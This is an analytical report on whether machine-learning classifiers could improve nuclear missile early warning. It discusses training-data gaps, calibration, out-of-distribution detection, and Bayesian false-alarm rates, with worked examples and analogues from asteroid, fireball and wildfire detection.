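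Several of the requirements would address faults that caused earlier alarms. DIU wants each output to carry a record of where its data came from, which could have revealed that the 1979 alarm came from test data. It also wants the software to distinguish closely spaced objects, which it says existing tools struggle to do. Doing this better would make a computer less likely to join echoes from two pieces of debris into one false track.

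The software must also attach a confidence score to each alert. DIU asks for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects even in "degraded data environments", such as when some sensors are missing. Software that can still separate the objects in those conditions is valuable. But a trustworthy score should usually fall when the evidence is poor, whereas the Thule radar reported the Moon as an attack with near-certainty.

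DIU lists three ways to use the alerts. With an analyst in the loop, a person reviews the alert before it triggers any action. With a human on the loop, the software proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. In an automated workflow, the alert goes straight to another machine. That machine could simply turn a second sensor towards an object, which might expose a false alarm sooner. The solicitation does not mention nuclear forces or say whether the alerts would reach the officers who assess a nuclear attack.

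Companies must demonstrate their software in an unclassified test environment, so the first demonstrations will probably not use the military's most sensitive records of real missile flights. DIU also favours companies that can generate or use synthetic (simulated) data, which may not match what real sensors record. A successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition.

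DIU does not appear to have announced a winner by early December 2026. That month, it chose Anduril, Raft and Snowflake for a related project to build prototypes that link the Space Force's fragmented ground systems, according to *DIU picks three companies for ‘Project Hydra’* (Lawrence, 2026). Private companies are also developing AI for missile defence. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) mentions partnerships between Northrop Grumman and the AI company Camgian, and between BAE and Scale AI. These partnerships concern missile defence more generally, and there is no public sign that their products feed into the US nuclear warning system.

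### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned missile shield over the United States, could give AI a larger role. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in its command system. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests, including one in New Mexico in June 2026, focused on that system's software and new links between sensors and weapons. Nine companies are helping guide the network's development.

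The Pentagon has not published the programme's design, and Novelly (2026), in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, reports that it forbade officials to discuss the programme in 2025. Public sources therefore do not show whether a machine-learning classifier would identify missiles, recommend which interceptor to fire or only help staff to manage data. Further tests depend on money that Congress had not approved as of August 2026.

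Golden Dome already has an official link to nuclear warning. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead STRATCOM, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written answers (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*) that STRATCOM and Space Command were working on Golden Dome's critical requirements, including attack warning and assessment, which warns the president of a missile attack. A missile shield and a nuclear warning system can share sensors but may need different alarm thresholds. Firing an interceptor at a research rocket would be an expensive mistake and might cause a diplomatic crisis, but retaliating because of one could start a nuclear war. Designers of a shield therefore have reason to accept more false alarms than a nuclear warning system should.

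### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Missile defence also came up in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official says the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming ICBM. The official says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in effect that the Pentagon could call and the company would work it out.

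Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said that it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence. The official dated the meeting to January 2026, but *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) places the exchange in early December and describes a question about hypersonic missiles. Neither report includes a recording or transcript, so the answer remains disputed, and neither explains what a language model would do in an interception that lasts minutes. The episode shows that the Pentagon wanted freedom to use such models against missiles, but not that one was helping to detect them.

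### Russia and China

There is much less public evidence about Russia and China. *Early warning*, a page of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, estimates that four of Russia's EKS satellites may have been working in January 2026. Four are probably enough to watch all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require ten. Russia could have an incentive to use machine learning to get more from so few satellites, but whether it does is unknown.

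Gebara (2026), a US defence official, also described China's shift towards launch on warning in written testimony to Congress. Chinese engineers could build learned classifiers into their new warning network from the start, but again there is no clear public evidence that they have. The lack of official statements shows little in either case. For example, the US Space Force's announcement of the FORGE delivery does not mention machine learning, and outsiders know of its use there because a contractor advertised it. Presidents Xi and Biden promised to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Messmer would like other nuclear powers to join them, but the promise does not stop either country from using AI to process warnings.

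### The case for using it

Supporters argue that machine learning could make nuclear war by mistake less likely. Messmer points out that an AI model can recognise patterns faster and analyse more data than a person, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Depp and Scharre (2024) also think AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, if its designers combine the precision of machines with the flexibility of human judgement. But Messmer warns of false alarms and of how little data exists from nuclear crises, and Depp and Scharre warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence.

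Faster software could save at most the three minutes or so that US warning teams now spend on analysis, which might give the president ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But the radars would still detect nothing until about minute ten, because the missile would be below their horizon until then. All the extra time would therefore come before a second kind of sensor had confirmed the attack. The three minutes might be more useful if the warning teams kept them to look for a harmless explanation before assigning a confidence level.

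Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, is less hopeful about speed, because the US system already processes data very quickly and AI might bring only "incremental improvements". He thinks these would do little to address the fear of starting a nuclear war by accident. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought that the system reduced the decision-maker's role to endorsing the sensor data. People such as Petrov have stopped false alarms by doubting the data, and Sankaran wants software that would give leaders evidence for such doubts. It would check an alert in several independent ways and, where possible, present evidence that no attack was under way. Its developers would train it on earlier false alarms.

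Leaders could not use such an adviser to tell a real attack from a false alarm if it made an equally persuasive case for restraint in both. Developers would need to test it on simulated attacks as well as false alarms, and measure how often it wrongly dismissed an attack. It would also need evidence that the main system lacked. In 1983, a second program that read the same satellite image might have made the same mistake about the sunlight, but one that also had the positions of the Sun and the satellite could have flagged the risk of reflections.

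The famous false alarms would make a poor training set on their own, because they are few and their causes vary so much. The military has many more ordinary cases, and the records of NORAD's routine missile display conferences, if they survive in usable form, would show how officers recognised harmless events. Most of these events were probably easy to dismiss, so a classifier trained on them would learn more about routine launches than about the rare events that confused experienced crews.

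Some of the promised benefits do not require machine learning. An accurate map would have prevented the Soviet false alarm of July 1978, and an ordinary database could have matched the Norwegian rocket to its launch notice if the notice had arrived. The case for learned classifiers is stronger where engineers cannot easily write a rule, such as distinguishing a faint plume from a bright cloud in a satellite image or sorting the fragments of a satellite that has just broken up. Classifiers could plausibly outperform the older software at those tasks, provided that their training data include enough examples of the harmless events they will have to classify.

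## Why would a classifier trained on incomplete data misread rare events?

Satellites and radars have recorded thousands of harmless launches and many missile tests, but never a nuclear attack. A classifier for missile warning would have to learn from this record how to tell an attack from a harmless launch. The armed forces keep their own results secret, but scientists have trained similar software on open data to sort space debris, asteroids and fireballs, and have published its mistakes.

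### How a classifier learns a boundary

Engineers first turn each recorded event into a list of numbers, such as a rocket's acceleration and the position of its launch site. They then attach a label, such as "missile" or "satellite launcher". A simple classifier multiplies each number by an adjustable weight and adds up the results to get a score, z. With two categories, a standard formula turns the score into a probability:

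p(missile) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, so the events that score exactly 0 form the boundary between the categories.

Training begins with arbitrary weights. For each example, the algorithm calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. The penalty is 0.01 if that probability was 99 per cent and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. The algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this until the boundary separates the examples about as well as it can. A neural network stacks many such sums in layers, so its boundary can curve.

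The penalty depends only on the examples, so training does not control where the boundary lies far from them. But the boundary still divides every possible combination of measurements, and the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so an event unlike anything in the training data still gets one of the existing labels. That label can also get a very high probability, because a simple classifier's score keeps growing with distance from the boundary.

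### A new launcher from a new site

Suppose that a classifier must choose between "missile" and "known satellite launcher" using only two measurements. One is the rocket's average acceleration, a, in units of g. A launcher that reaches 7.8 km/s in eight minutes averages about 1.7 g, and a missile that reaches 6.9 km/s in three minutes averages about 3.9 g. The other measurement, S, is 0 if the rocket left from a known space centre and 1 if it did not. Training might then produce a score like this:

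z = 2a + 4S − 8

These weights are invented, but a real classifier would probably also learn to associate fast acceleration and unfamiliar sites with missiles.

| Event | a | S | z | Probability of "missile" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known launcher, known space centre | 1.7 | 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| ICBM from a silo | 3.9 | 1 | 3.8 | 98% |
| New liquid-fuel launcher, new site | 1.7 | 1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| New solid-fuel launcher, new site | 3.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |
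| Small research rocket, new site | 5.0 | 1 | 6.0 | 99.8% |
| ICBM from a known space centre | 3.9 | 0 | −0.2 | 45% |

The classifier handles the first two events well because they resemble its training data. It misclassifies the new solid-fuel launcher as a missile, with a probability of 88 per cent. It is even more confident that the research rocket is a missile, because the rocket accelerates faster than anything in the training data and so lies further from the decision boundary than a real ICBM. It misses the attack in the last event because the familiar launch site outweighs the missile's acceleration.

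The classifier makes all of these errors while working as designed, because its weights fit the examples it was trained on. A real classifier would use far more measurements and make fewer crude mistakes, but it would still have to put every new rocket into a category it already has.

### What the training data leave out

Because nobody has recorded a nuclear attack, developers have to use substitutes such as test launches, conventional missiles fired in regional wars, and simulations. A real attack might differ from all of these, so the lack of real examples mainly leads classifiers to miss attacks. It also limits testing. If a classifier catches every one of n independent test missiles, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. (With a miss rate of m, the chance of catching all n is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when m is about 3/n.) After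 a perfect record on 300 missiles, the miss rate could therefore be as high as about 1 per cent, and this limit applies only to attacks that resemble the tests.

#### Tests are not attacks

A missile test usually involves one or a few missiles flying from a familiar site to a familiar target area, often after public notice. An attack could involve hundreds of missiles, launched from silos and submarines that have never fired one, on paths no test has used. A classifier that learned to recognise missiles partly by their test sites could miss missiles launched from elsewhere.

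If developers label test launches as threats, the classifier will tend to raise false alarms over training shots like those from the Kuril Islands in 1980. If they label the tests harmless, it may miss an attack by the same type of missile. Because the rocket is identical in both cases, the classifier would need other information, above all where the missile is heading. Unusual tests can also cause false alarms, as the Soviet missile that flew to 4,000 kilometres did in 1985.

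#### New rockets and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it meets in use. New rockets, launch sites and orbits constantly create it. Some of the rockets launched in 2025 were not flying five years earlier. New launchers mainly cause false alarms, but a new type of missile could cause the classifier to miss an attack, especially if the missile climbed like a satellite launcher.

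ATLAS, the Asteroid Terrestrial-impact Last Alert System, uses telescopes to look for asteroids that might hit the Earth. As in missile warning, missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. In *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey*, Chyba Rabeendran and Denneau (2021) trained one neural network to sort small images into eight types, including asteroids, comets and several kinds of camera fault, and a second to judge whether a series of four images showed a real moving object. To avoid losing asteroids, they weighted errors on real objects four times as heavily as errors on false ones.

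On a month of data held out of training, the system kept 99.6 per cent of the real objects and rejected 90.8 per cent of the false ones. In live use over 12 nights, it judged 3,075 candidates and lost none of the 289 real objects. The share of false detections ranged from 0.2 to 9.1 per cent a night, and the nightly rates imply that about 100 false candidates got through. Most of these came from a single fault missing from the training images, a bright horizontal streak that appears when a planet is close to the field of view.

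The same unfamiliarity also made the system reject real objects. During deployment it often classified bright comets as camera faults, until Chyba Rabeendran and Denneau added a category for comets. The researchers had deliberately left out stray reflections and the effects of clouds because these were too rare and varied to collect good examples. They could find such gaps by using the system every night and then retrain it. A missile-warning crew might not get that chance before having to judge an unfamiliar launch.

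#### How well do classifiers identify new space objects?

Telescopes record how the brightness of a piece of space debris changes as it turns, and software can use this light curve to identify the object. In *Machine learning-based classification for Single Photon Space Debris Light Curves*, Trummer, Reza and colleagues (2024) sorted objects into five families with 90.7 per cent accuracy.

The conditions were favourable, however. The researchers chose 852 clear curves by eye from a catalogue of more than 6,500. One of the five families contained a single satellite and another contained two. They did not split any curve between training and testing, but different curves of the same object could appear in both, so the result mainly shows that the software could recognise objects it had already seen. In a broader test with only three types of object, accuracy fell to about 86 per cent, and one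 version labelled active satellites as rocket bodies 22 per cent of the time. That test left out inactive satellites and other debris because including them would have made the categories very unequal in size.

*Light-Curve Classification of Resident Space Objects for Space Situational Awareness* (2026), a review of 29 studies, warns that repeated observations of the same objects inflate reported accuracy, and recommends testing classifiers on objects absent from the training data. The review also found that the largest public archive, run by a Russian observatory, withholds its observations of objects belonging to Russia and several other former Soviet states for political reasons. Military archives presumably cover such objects better, but they will have gaps wherever a rival hides its tests.

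Kyselica, Hrobár and colleagues (2025), in *LCDC*, used that archive for a harder task, distinguishing six types of rocket body, which look much more alike than a rocket and a satellite do. They assembled 7,080 samples, and the best of five models was right 72.5 per cent of the time. They considered testing the models on new objects but did not because they had too few objects, with just 14 Chinese rocket bodies accounting for more than 60 per cent of the tracks for their type.

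These studies are only loosely comparable to missile warning. They use sunlight reflected from objects that have been in orbit for months or years, while a warning satellite detects a burning engine. The time available also matters. One classifier for objects in low orbit was right 75 per cent of the time with two minutes of data and 97 per cent with five, and US warning teams have about three minutes to judge a launch.

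#### Rare harmless events

Class imbalance means some categories have many more training examples than others. Training lowers the average penalty for mistakes across all examples, so a classifier can do well overall while getting a rare category badly wrong. In missile warning, the rare categories include large research rockets, failed launches and some kinds of re-entering debris. A shortage of these examples will mainly cause false alarms, because the classifier has not learned how unusual a harmless event can look.

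Kyselica and colleagues' data show how large the effect might be. They trained an older method on their unbalanced collection, which had 2,266 training samples of the Chinese CZ-3B rocket but only 233 of the American Delta 4. It recognised 9 per cent of the Delta 4 samples in the test, about six out of 70. In the original work, which used 500 samples of each type, the same method recognised 85 per cent. Kyselica and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair because the training conditions differed. Imbalance probably doesn't explain all of the drop, since recognition of the Atlas 5 Centaur also fell from 78 to 33 per cent, even though it had more than 1,000 training samples.

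Developers can make rare examples count for more in training, but this moves the boundary between what the classifier labels harmless and what it labels an attack. Extra weight on rare harmless events reduces false alarms but risks more missed attacks, and extra weight on missiles does the reverse.

Weather satellite data are even more imbalanced. The lightning detectors on the American GOES satellites record millions of lightning strikes a day and only a handful of exploding meteors, according to *Finding Fireballs in Lightning* (2024). Smith, Morris and colleagues explain how the signals differ in *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (2021). Lightning flickers and jumps about, whereas an exploding meteor usually brightens gradually, fades quickly and moves in a straight line. Sunlight glinting off water can brighten just as smoothly as a meteor, but it lasts longer and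 wanders.

Smith and colleagues first used six hand-written filters to find fireballs. The filters typically produced more than 50 detections per satellite each day, most of them false, and even more when there was a lot of glint, the kind of reflected sunlight that fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983. They then trained a random forest, a method in which many simple decision trees vote on the answer, and it clearly outperformed the filters. After several rounds of retraining, almost nine in ten of its detections were real fireballs.

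Still, a person checks each detection before NASA publishes it, and the figure of nine in ten doesn't include the fireballs the software missed. The training labels came from people who checked what earlier versions had found, so a kind of fireball those versions missed might never enter the training data. The science magazine Eos reports that the detectors are more sensitive to faster fireballs, which biases the collection.

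Europe is now building a similar system. ESA's *Fireballs and lightning, very, very frightening* (2026) reports that the lightning detector on a new Meteosat weather satellite picks up clear fireballs almost every day. But a fireball that many people in central Europe saw on 8 March 2026 produced only a faint signal in one pixel. Rubbrecht, Kokou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards automated meteor detection from space with MTG-LI*, outline the software that will separate fireballs from lightning, but they have not published its error rates.

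#### Simulated attacks

Simulations can fill some of these gaps, since developers can generate as many attacks as they like. But each simulated attack depends on its designers' assumptions about how many missiles an enemy would fire, on what paths and with what decoys. A classifier trained on massive attacks might miss a small one. If the designers left out a harmless event that resembles their simulated attacks, as the designers of the Thule radar's software left out the Moon, the classifier would raise a false alarm.

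The light-curve review shows how much accuracy can depend on the source of the data. Models trained and tested on simulated light curves routinely reached 95 to 99 per cent accuracy, while results on measured curves ranged from 75 to 92 per cent. The two groups of studies used different objects and methods, so the difference does not precisely measure the harm from relying on simulated data. Simulated data can also help. In one of the reviewed studies, a network trained on simulated curves and then adjusted with real ones reached 78.3 per cent on real data, about 3 per cent better than a network trained on the real data alone.

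A missile-warning classifier has another problem if all the attacks in its training data are simulated and all the harmless events are real. It could learn to separate them by some trivial difference, such as the simulation's cleaner background noise. It would then do very well in tests but miss a real attack, because the sensor data would contain real noise. Developers can reduce this risk by adding simulated missiles to real sensor recordings and simulating harmless launches in the same way, but they still wouldn't know what an enemy is planning.

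### Can officers trust the confidence score?

Calibration is the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each of 100 launches an 80 per cent probability of being a missile, about 80 of them will be missiles. Developers check this by grouping past events by their scores and counting the correct answers in each group. They have no past nuclear missile attacks to count. They can check the scores on tests and simulations, but good calibration there does not guarantee it for a new kind of event.

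The ATLAS system gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to a "moving object" that was only image noise, and 0.74 to a faint real asteroid, which it rejected because the cut-off was 0.8. Anyone who read these scores as probabilities would have trusted the noise more than the asteroid. Chyba Rabeendran and Denneau picked these cases by hand to illustrate the system's difficulties, so they do not show how common such errors were.

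Giving extra weight to one category also distorts the scores. If the true probability that an object is real is p, and mistakes on real objects count four times as much, the score with the lowest expected penalty is

4p / (4p + 1 − p)

An object with an even chance of being real then gets a score of 0.8, and one with a 20 per cent chance gets 0.5. This is reasonable for a system that must not miss anything. Developers can convert the scores back into probabilities, and would need to do so before showing results to officers, who might otherwise read 0.8 as an 80 per cent chance that the object is real.

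An enemy could also try to cause a misreading. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that carefully altered data can make a neural network misidentify something with high confidence. They knew of no complete solution at the time and concluded that machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control.

### What an "unknown" category changes

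Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data. A classifier that uses it could label an unfamiliar rocket "unknown" instead of assigning every rocket to a familiar category.

The easiest method is to flag any event that the classifier labels with low confidence. In the example of the new launcher, a rule that flagged everything below 70 per cent would catch the liquid-fuel launcher, which the classifier labels a known launcher with 65 per cent confidence. It would also catch the ICBM from the space centre. But it would miss both false alarms, the solid-fuel launcher (88 per cent) and the research rocket (99.8 per cent).

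*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that a classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between the known labels, not whether any of them fits. Another common method for detecting unfamiliar data checks whether an object's learned features are far from those of the training examples. This can fail because the classifier learned features that separate the known categories, and these may leave out whatever makes a new object different. The paper concludes that using such classifiers to detect unfamiliar data is "fundamentally flawed".

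A separate check on the measurements would do better in the example. Suppose the known launchers average 1.7 g and the missiles 3.9 g, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 g, and the check flags anything more than 2.5 standard deviations from both averages. The solid-fuel launcher, at 3.0 g, is three standard deviations below the missiles and more than four above the launchers, so the check labels it "unknown", as it does the research rocket. But no check can flag a rocket as new if its measurements look like those of a familiar missile. Another new launcher that averaged 3.7 g would pass the check, and the classifier would call it a missile with a probability of 97 per cent.

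The check would also flag harmless changes, such as a new sensor that measures acceleration slightly differently. It would flag a new enemy missile as readily as a new satellite launcher, so an "unknown" result would not show that a launch was harmless.

US warning teams must still report no, medium or high confidence in a threat. If they treated "unknown" as medium confidence, the alert would go to the president and the new category would change little. If they treated it as no confidence, they might dismiss a real attack by a new missile. An "unknown" result is most useful if it starts a quick search for specific evidence, such as a launch notice, a view from another satellite or a predicted impact point in the open sea.

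Scientists did something similar after a fireball over the Atlantic on 1 April 2026. Data from US government sensors implied such a high speed that they wanted independent confirmation, so they checked it using the lightning detectors on two weather satellites, as ESA's *Lightning watch satellites spotted mystery Atlantic fireball* describes. They had no deadline, but a warning team would have to finish within minutes, which is only realistic if the second source is already connected.

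### Would more launches or physical rules fill the gaps?

These concerns are weaker for routine launches, because a classifier has many examples to learn from. The United States, China and Russia alone carry out about 300 harmless launches a year, so a classifier should learn very well what an ordinary satellite launch looks like. It could then recognise most normal traffic quickly and leave analysts more time for the rest.

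The argument is weaker for rare events, because most launches repeat the same few rockets, sites and orbits. Another hundred launches of a familiar rocket add little information about an unfamiliar one. Trummer and colleagues found that accuracy on their debris data began to level off once they used about 80 per cent of the curves, which suggests that more data of the same kind would not have helped much. Records of harmless launches, however plentiful, also contain no attacks, so they can't be used to measure how many attacks a classifier would miss.

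Engineers can combine learned classifiers with physical rules, an approach that research on gas leaks supports. Satellites can detect methane plumes because the gas absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, but some ground surfaces produce similar signals. In 2025, *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* reported that these false signals had so far prevented fully automatic detection in regular use. In 2026, *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* presented a system in which a learned model picks out possible plumes and a physical model checks whether the light matches what the gas would absorb. The combination far outperformed machine learning alone. In two years of data from EMIT, a NASA instrument, it also found 157 methane releases that earlier work had missed.

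Missile-warning systems could divide the work in the same way. A learned model would pick out a faint moving plume, and physical calculations would check the position of the Sun, the rocket's possible paths and where it would land. These checks could rule out the Moon, many reflections and tracks that no missile could follow, but they could not distinguish a satellite launcher from a missile early in flight.

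Written rules have gaps as well. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based systems, which nuclear forces have used for decades, often do badly in unfamiliar situations. The ATLAS asteroid survey photographed 2019 OK, an asteroid about 100 metres across, three days before the observations that led to its discovery. The asteroid moved so slowly across the sky that it looked stationary, and it failed the survey's ordinary quality checks, which did not use the neural networks. It later passed within 70,000 kilometres of the Earth. Adding rules to a classifier reduces errors only if the rules correctly handle events that the classifier misreads.

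Wildfire detection is probably the closest publicly documented analogue for early-warning sensors. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes small neural networks that detect fires in infrared images at wavelengths of 3 to 4 micrometres, between the two bands in which rocket plumes shine most strongly. The fires can be smaller than one pixel, and pixels without fire vastly outnumber those with it. Unlike a missile, a fire stays in place, so a satellite can look again, and nobody is trying to disguise it.

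Satellite wildfire detection also shows how hard it is to tell whether a learned system is better. *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection* (2026) notes that the established fire-detection software has a high false-alarm rate. But it was unclear whether earlier learned models did better across the wide range of weather and terrain a satellite covers, so the study compared its own model directly with the established software.

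To compare old and new missile-warning software fairly, developers would leave whole rocket families and launch sites out of the training data, then count how often each version misclassified those launches as missiles. They could also leave out missile types to estimate how often each version would miss an attack. Developers already have the records to run both tests, but no government has published such results.

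## How often would an accurate classifier still raise a false alarm?

Even if a classifier passed such tests, most of its peacetime alarms would be false, because almost every event it classified would be harmless. The number of false alarms would depend on its error rate and on how many ambiguous events it classified. The best public figures for the number of such events are more than forty years old.

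### How many events do officers have to judge?

Hart and Goldwater counted routine missile display conferences separately from those that officers held to evaluate a possible threat to North America. In 1979, there were 1,544 routine conferences and 78 on possible threats. In the first half of 1980, there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Routine conferences dealt with detections that did not look like a threatening launch, or with sensor changes that might produce odd data. Only two of the four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months involved real objects, the rocket body and the Kuril Islands launches.

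*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant who used figures from NORAD, contains a longer series.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
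| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold in six years. Marsh explains that this happened because operators had to calibrate and test new, more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. Of these causes, only the Soviet tests involved more rocket launches. Even when intelligence had predicted a test, officers followed the procedure for an unknown threat until the missile's predicted impact point, usually in the ocean, showed that it was harmless.

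The last column of the table is less reliable. On 21 June 1978 the Pentagon's command centre held a seven-minute threat assessment conference because of a computer error in the PARCS radar system. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski that it was "the third such Threat Assessment Call this year", but NORAD's figures show only two for all of 1978. The Pentagon may have counted a call that NORAD did not.

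The count for 1980 is firmer. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from 6 June, supports the senators' count of four threat assessment conferences. It indicates that officers resolved that day's alarm, the second chip alarm, at a lower level, although Sheena Phillips listed it as a fifth conference in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, an article in The Harvard Crimson.

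NORAD has chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). The amount of data has grown. In July 2025, Lieutenant General David Miller said that the Space Force's missile-warning unit had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. He did not say how many had looked like a possible attack on North America, so the examples below use the 78 doubtful events of 1979.

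### Bayes' rule and the meaning of an alarm

The base rate is how common real attacks are among all the events a system must judge. Bayes' rule combines it with the classifier's error rates to give the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the probability, before the classifier judges an event, that the event is an attack. The detection rate, d, is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless events that do.

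Suppose that a classifier detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless events. It classifies 78 doubtful events a year, and the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 10,000, a figure used only for illustration because nobody knows the true chance. In 10,000 years the classifier would process about 780,000 harmless events and, on average, one attack. It would raise 7,800 false alarms and would almost certainly detect the attack. About one alarm in 7,900 would be real, and a false alarm would occur roughly every 15 months.

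Nearly all of the classifier's alarms would still be false under different assumptions. If the yearly chance of attack were as high as 1 in 100, 79 alarms out of 80 would be false. With the 255 doubtful events of 1983 and the original chance of attack, only about one alarm in 26,000 would be real. If the classifier also judged the routine events of 1979, with the same error rate, it would raise about 16 false alarms a year, though it would probably make fewer errors on routine events because most are easy to classify.

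The assumed false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is close to what people and machines together achieved in 1979 and 1980. In those years there were 147 display conferences on possible threats and two threat assessment conferences caused by real objects in the sky, a ratio of 1.4 per cent. With so few cases, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 per cent. From 1981 to 1983 there were 659 conferences on possible threats, and none led to a threat assessment conference. The drop may partly reflect a change in NORAD's practice. Marsh writes that if a sensor site did not confirm a launch, NORAD's commander would now probably look for a fault before calling a threat assessment conference.

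Bayes' rule is easier to apply with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by d/f, which is 99 in this example. If officers in a crisis thought a doubtful event had a 1 in 100 chance of being an attack, the odds before the alarm would be 1 to 99, and the alarm would make them even. The rocket, the sensor data and the classifier's output could all be the same as in peacetime. The estimate of 1 in 100 would come from the officers' reading of the crisis, and it might be wrong.

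The table shows the probability that an alarm is real for three false-alarm rates, with detection fixed at 99 per cent.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.01% | False-alarm rate 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 780,000 (the peacetime example) | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 80 | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |

To make a peacetime alarm more likely real than false, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

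### How much does a second sensor help?

The United States relies on dual phenomenology to reach such low rates. If a satellite and a radar each misread 1 per cent of harmless events, and their mistakes are independent, both will misread the same event only once in 10,000 times. But the general rule for two mistakes is

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

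The last term equals 1 per cent only if the two mistakes are independent. The table shows what happens when the term is higher, assuming 78 doubtful events a year and a 98 per cent chance that both sensors detect a real attack.

| Chance that the second sensor repeats the mistake | Time between joint false alarms | Joint alarm is real, peacetime | Joint alarm is real, if the prior chance was 1 in 100 |
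|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 128 years | 1 in 81 | 99% |
| 10% | 13 years | 1 in 800 | 91% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 1 in 4,000 | 66% |
| 100% | 1.3 years | 1 in 8,000 | 50% |

Sunlight on a cloud belongs near the top of the table, because a radar will detect nothing there. A falling rocket body belongs somewhere in the middle, because it glows as it re-enters. A research rocket or satellite launcher belongs near the bottom. If its climb makes it look like a missile in the satellite data, it will probably look like one on radar too. Radar echoes confirm that there is a rocket, but they help to show that it is harmless only once the track is long enough to reveal where it is going.

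Machine learning could give satellite and radar errors another common cause. Developers might train one classifier on satellite data and another on radar data, but label both sets from the same list of known rockets. Neither classifier would then be trained to recognize a new solid-fuel launcher missing from the list. Separate accuracy figures would not show how often both classifiers make mistakes together, so developers would need to test them on the same unfamiliar launches and count the joint mistakes.

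The Cold War rules also allowed intelligence to confirm a sensor's warning. In the appendix to their paper, Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, which describes how NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment, so a single false alarm could be enough if intelligence indicated that a crisis had made war more likely. Officers can reasonably include a crisis in their prior probability of an attack if they do it once, with numbers that fit the evidence. But intelligence about a crisis doesn't show whether a particular rocket is a missile, so counting it as equal to a radar track gives it far too much weight.

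### How much testing would prove a low false-alarm rate?

A developer would have trouble proving a false-alarm rate below one in a million. The 3/n limit on what successful missile tests can show also applies here, so the developer would need about three million independent harmless events without a false alarm. With one false alarm, the developer would need about 4.7 million events, and with two, about 6.3 million.

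In 1979 officers held 1,622 display conferences of both kinds. At that pace, three million events would take about 1,850 years. Three million of the doubtful events, which matter most, would take more than 38,000 years. Today's sensors record more events. If "tens of thousands" of infrared events in two years means 20,000 to 90,000, three million would take roughly 70 to 300 years.

Developers can run a classifier on stored recordings instead of waiting for new events, but they can't count recordings that they used to train it. Repeated launches of one rocket from one site are also not independent tests. After a major software update, the old version's clean record does not fully carry over to the new one, and the Space Force's FORGE software is meant to change continually.

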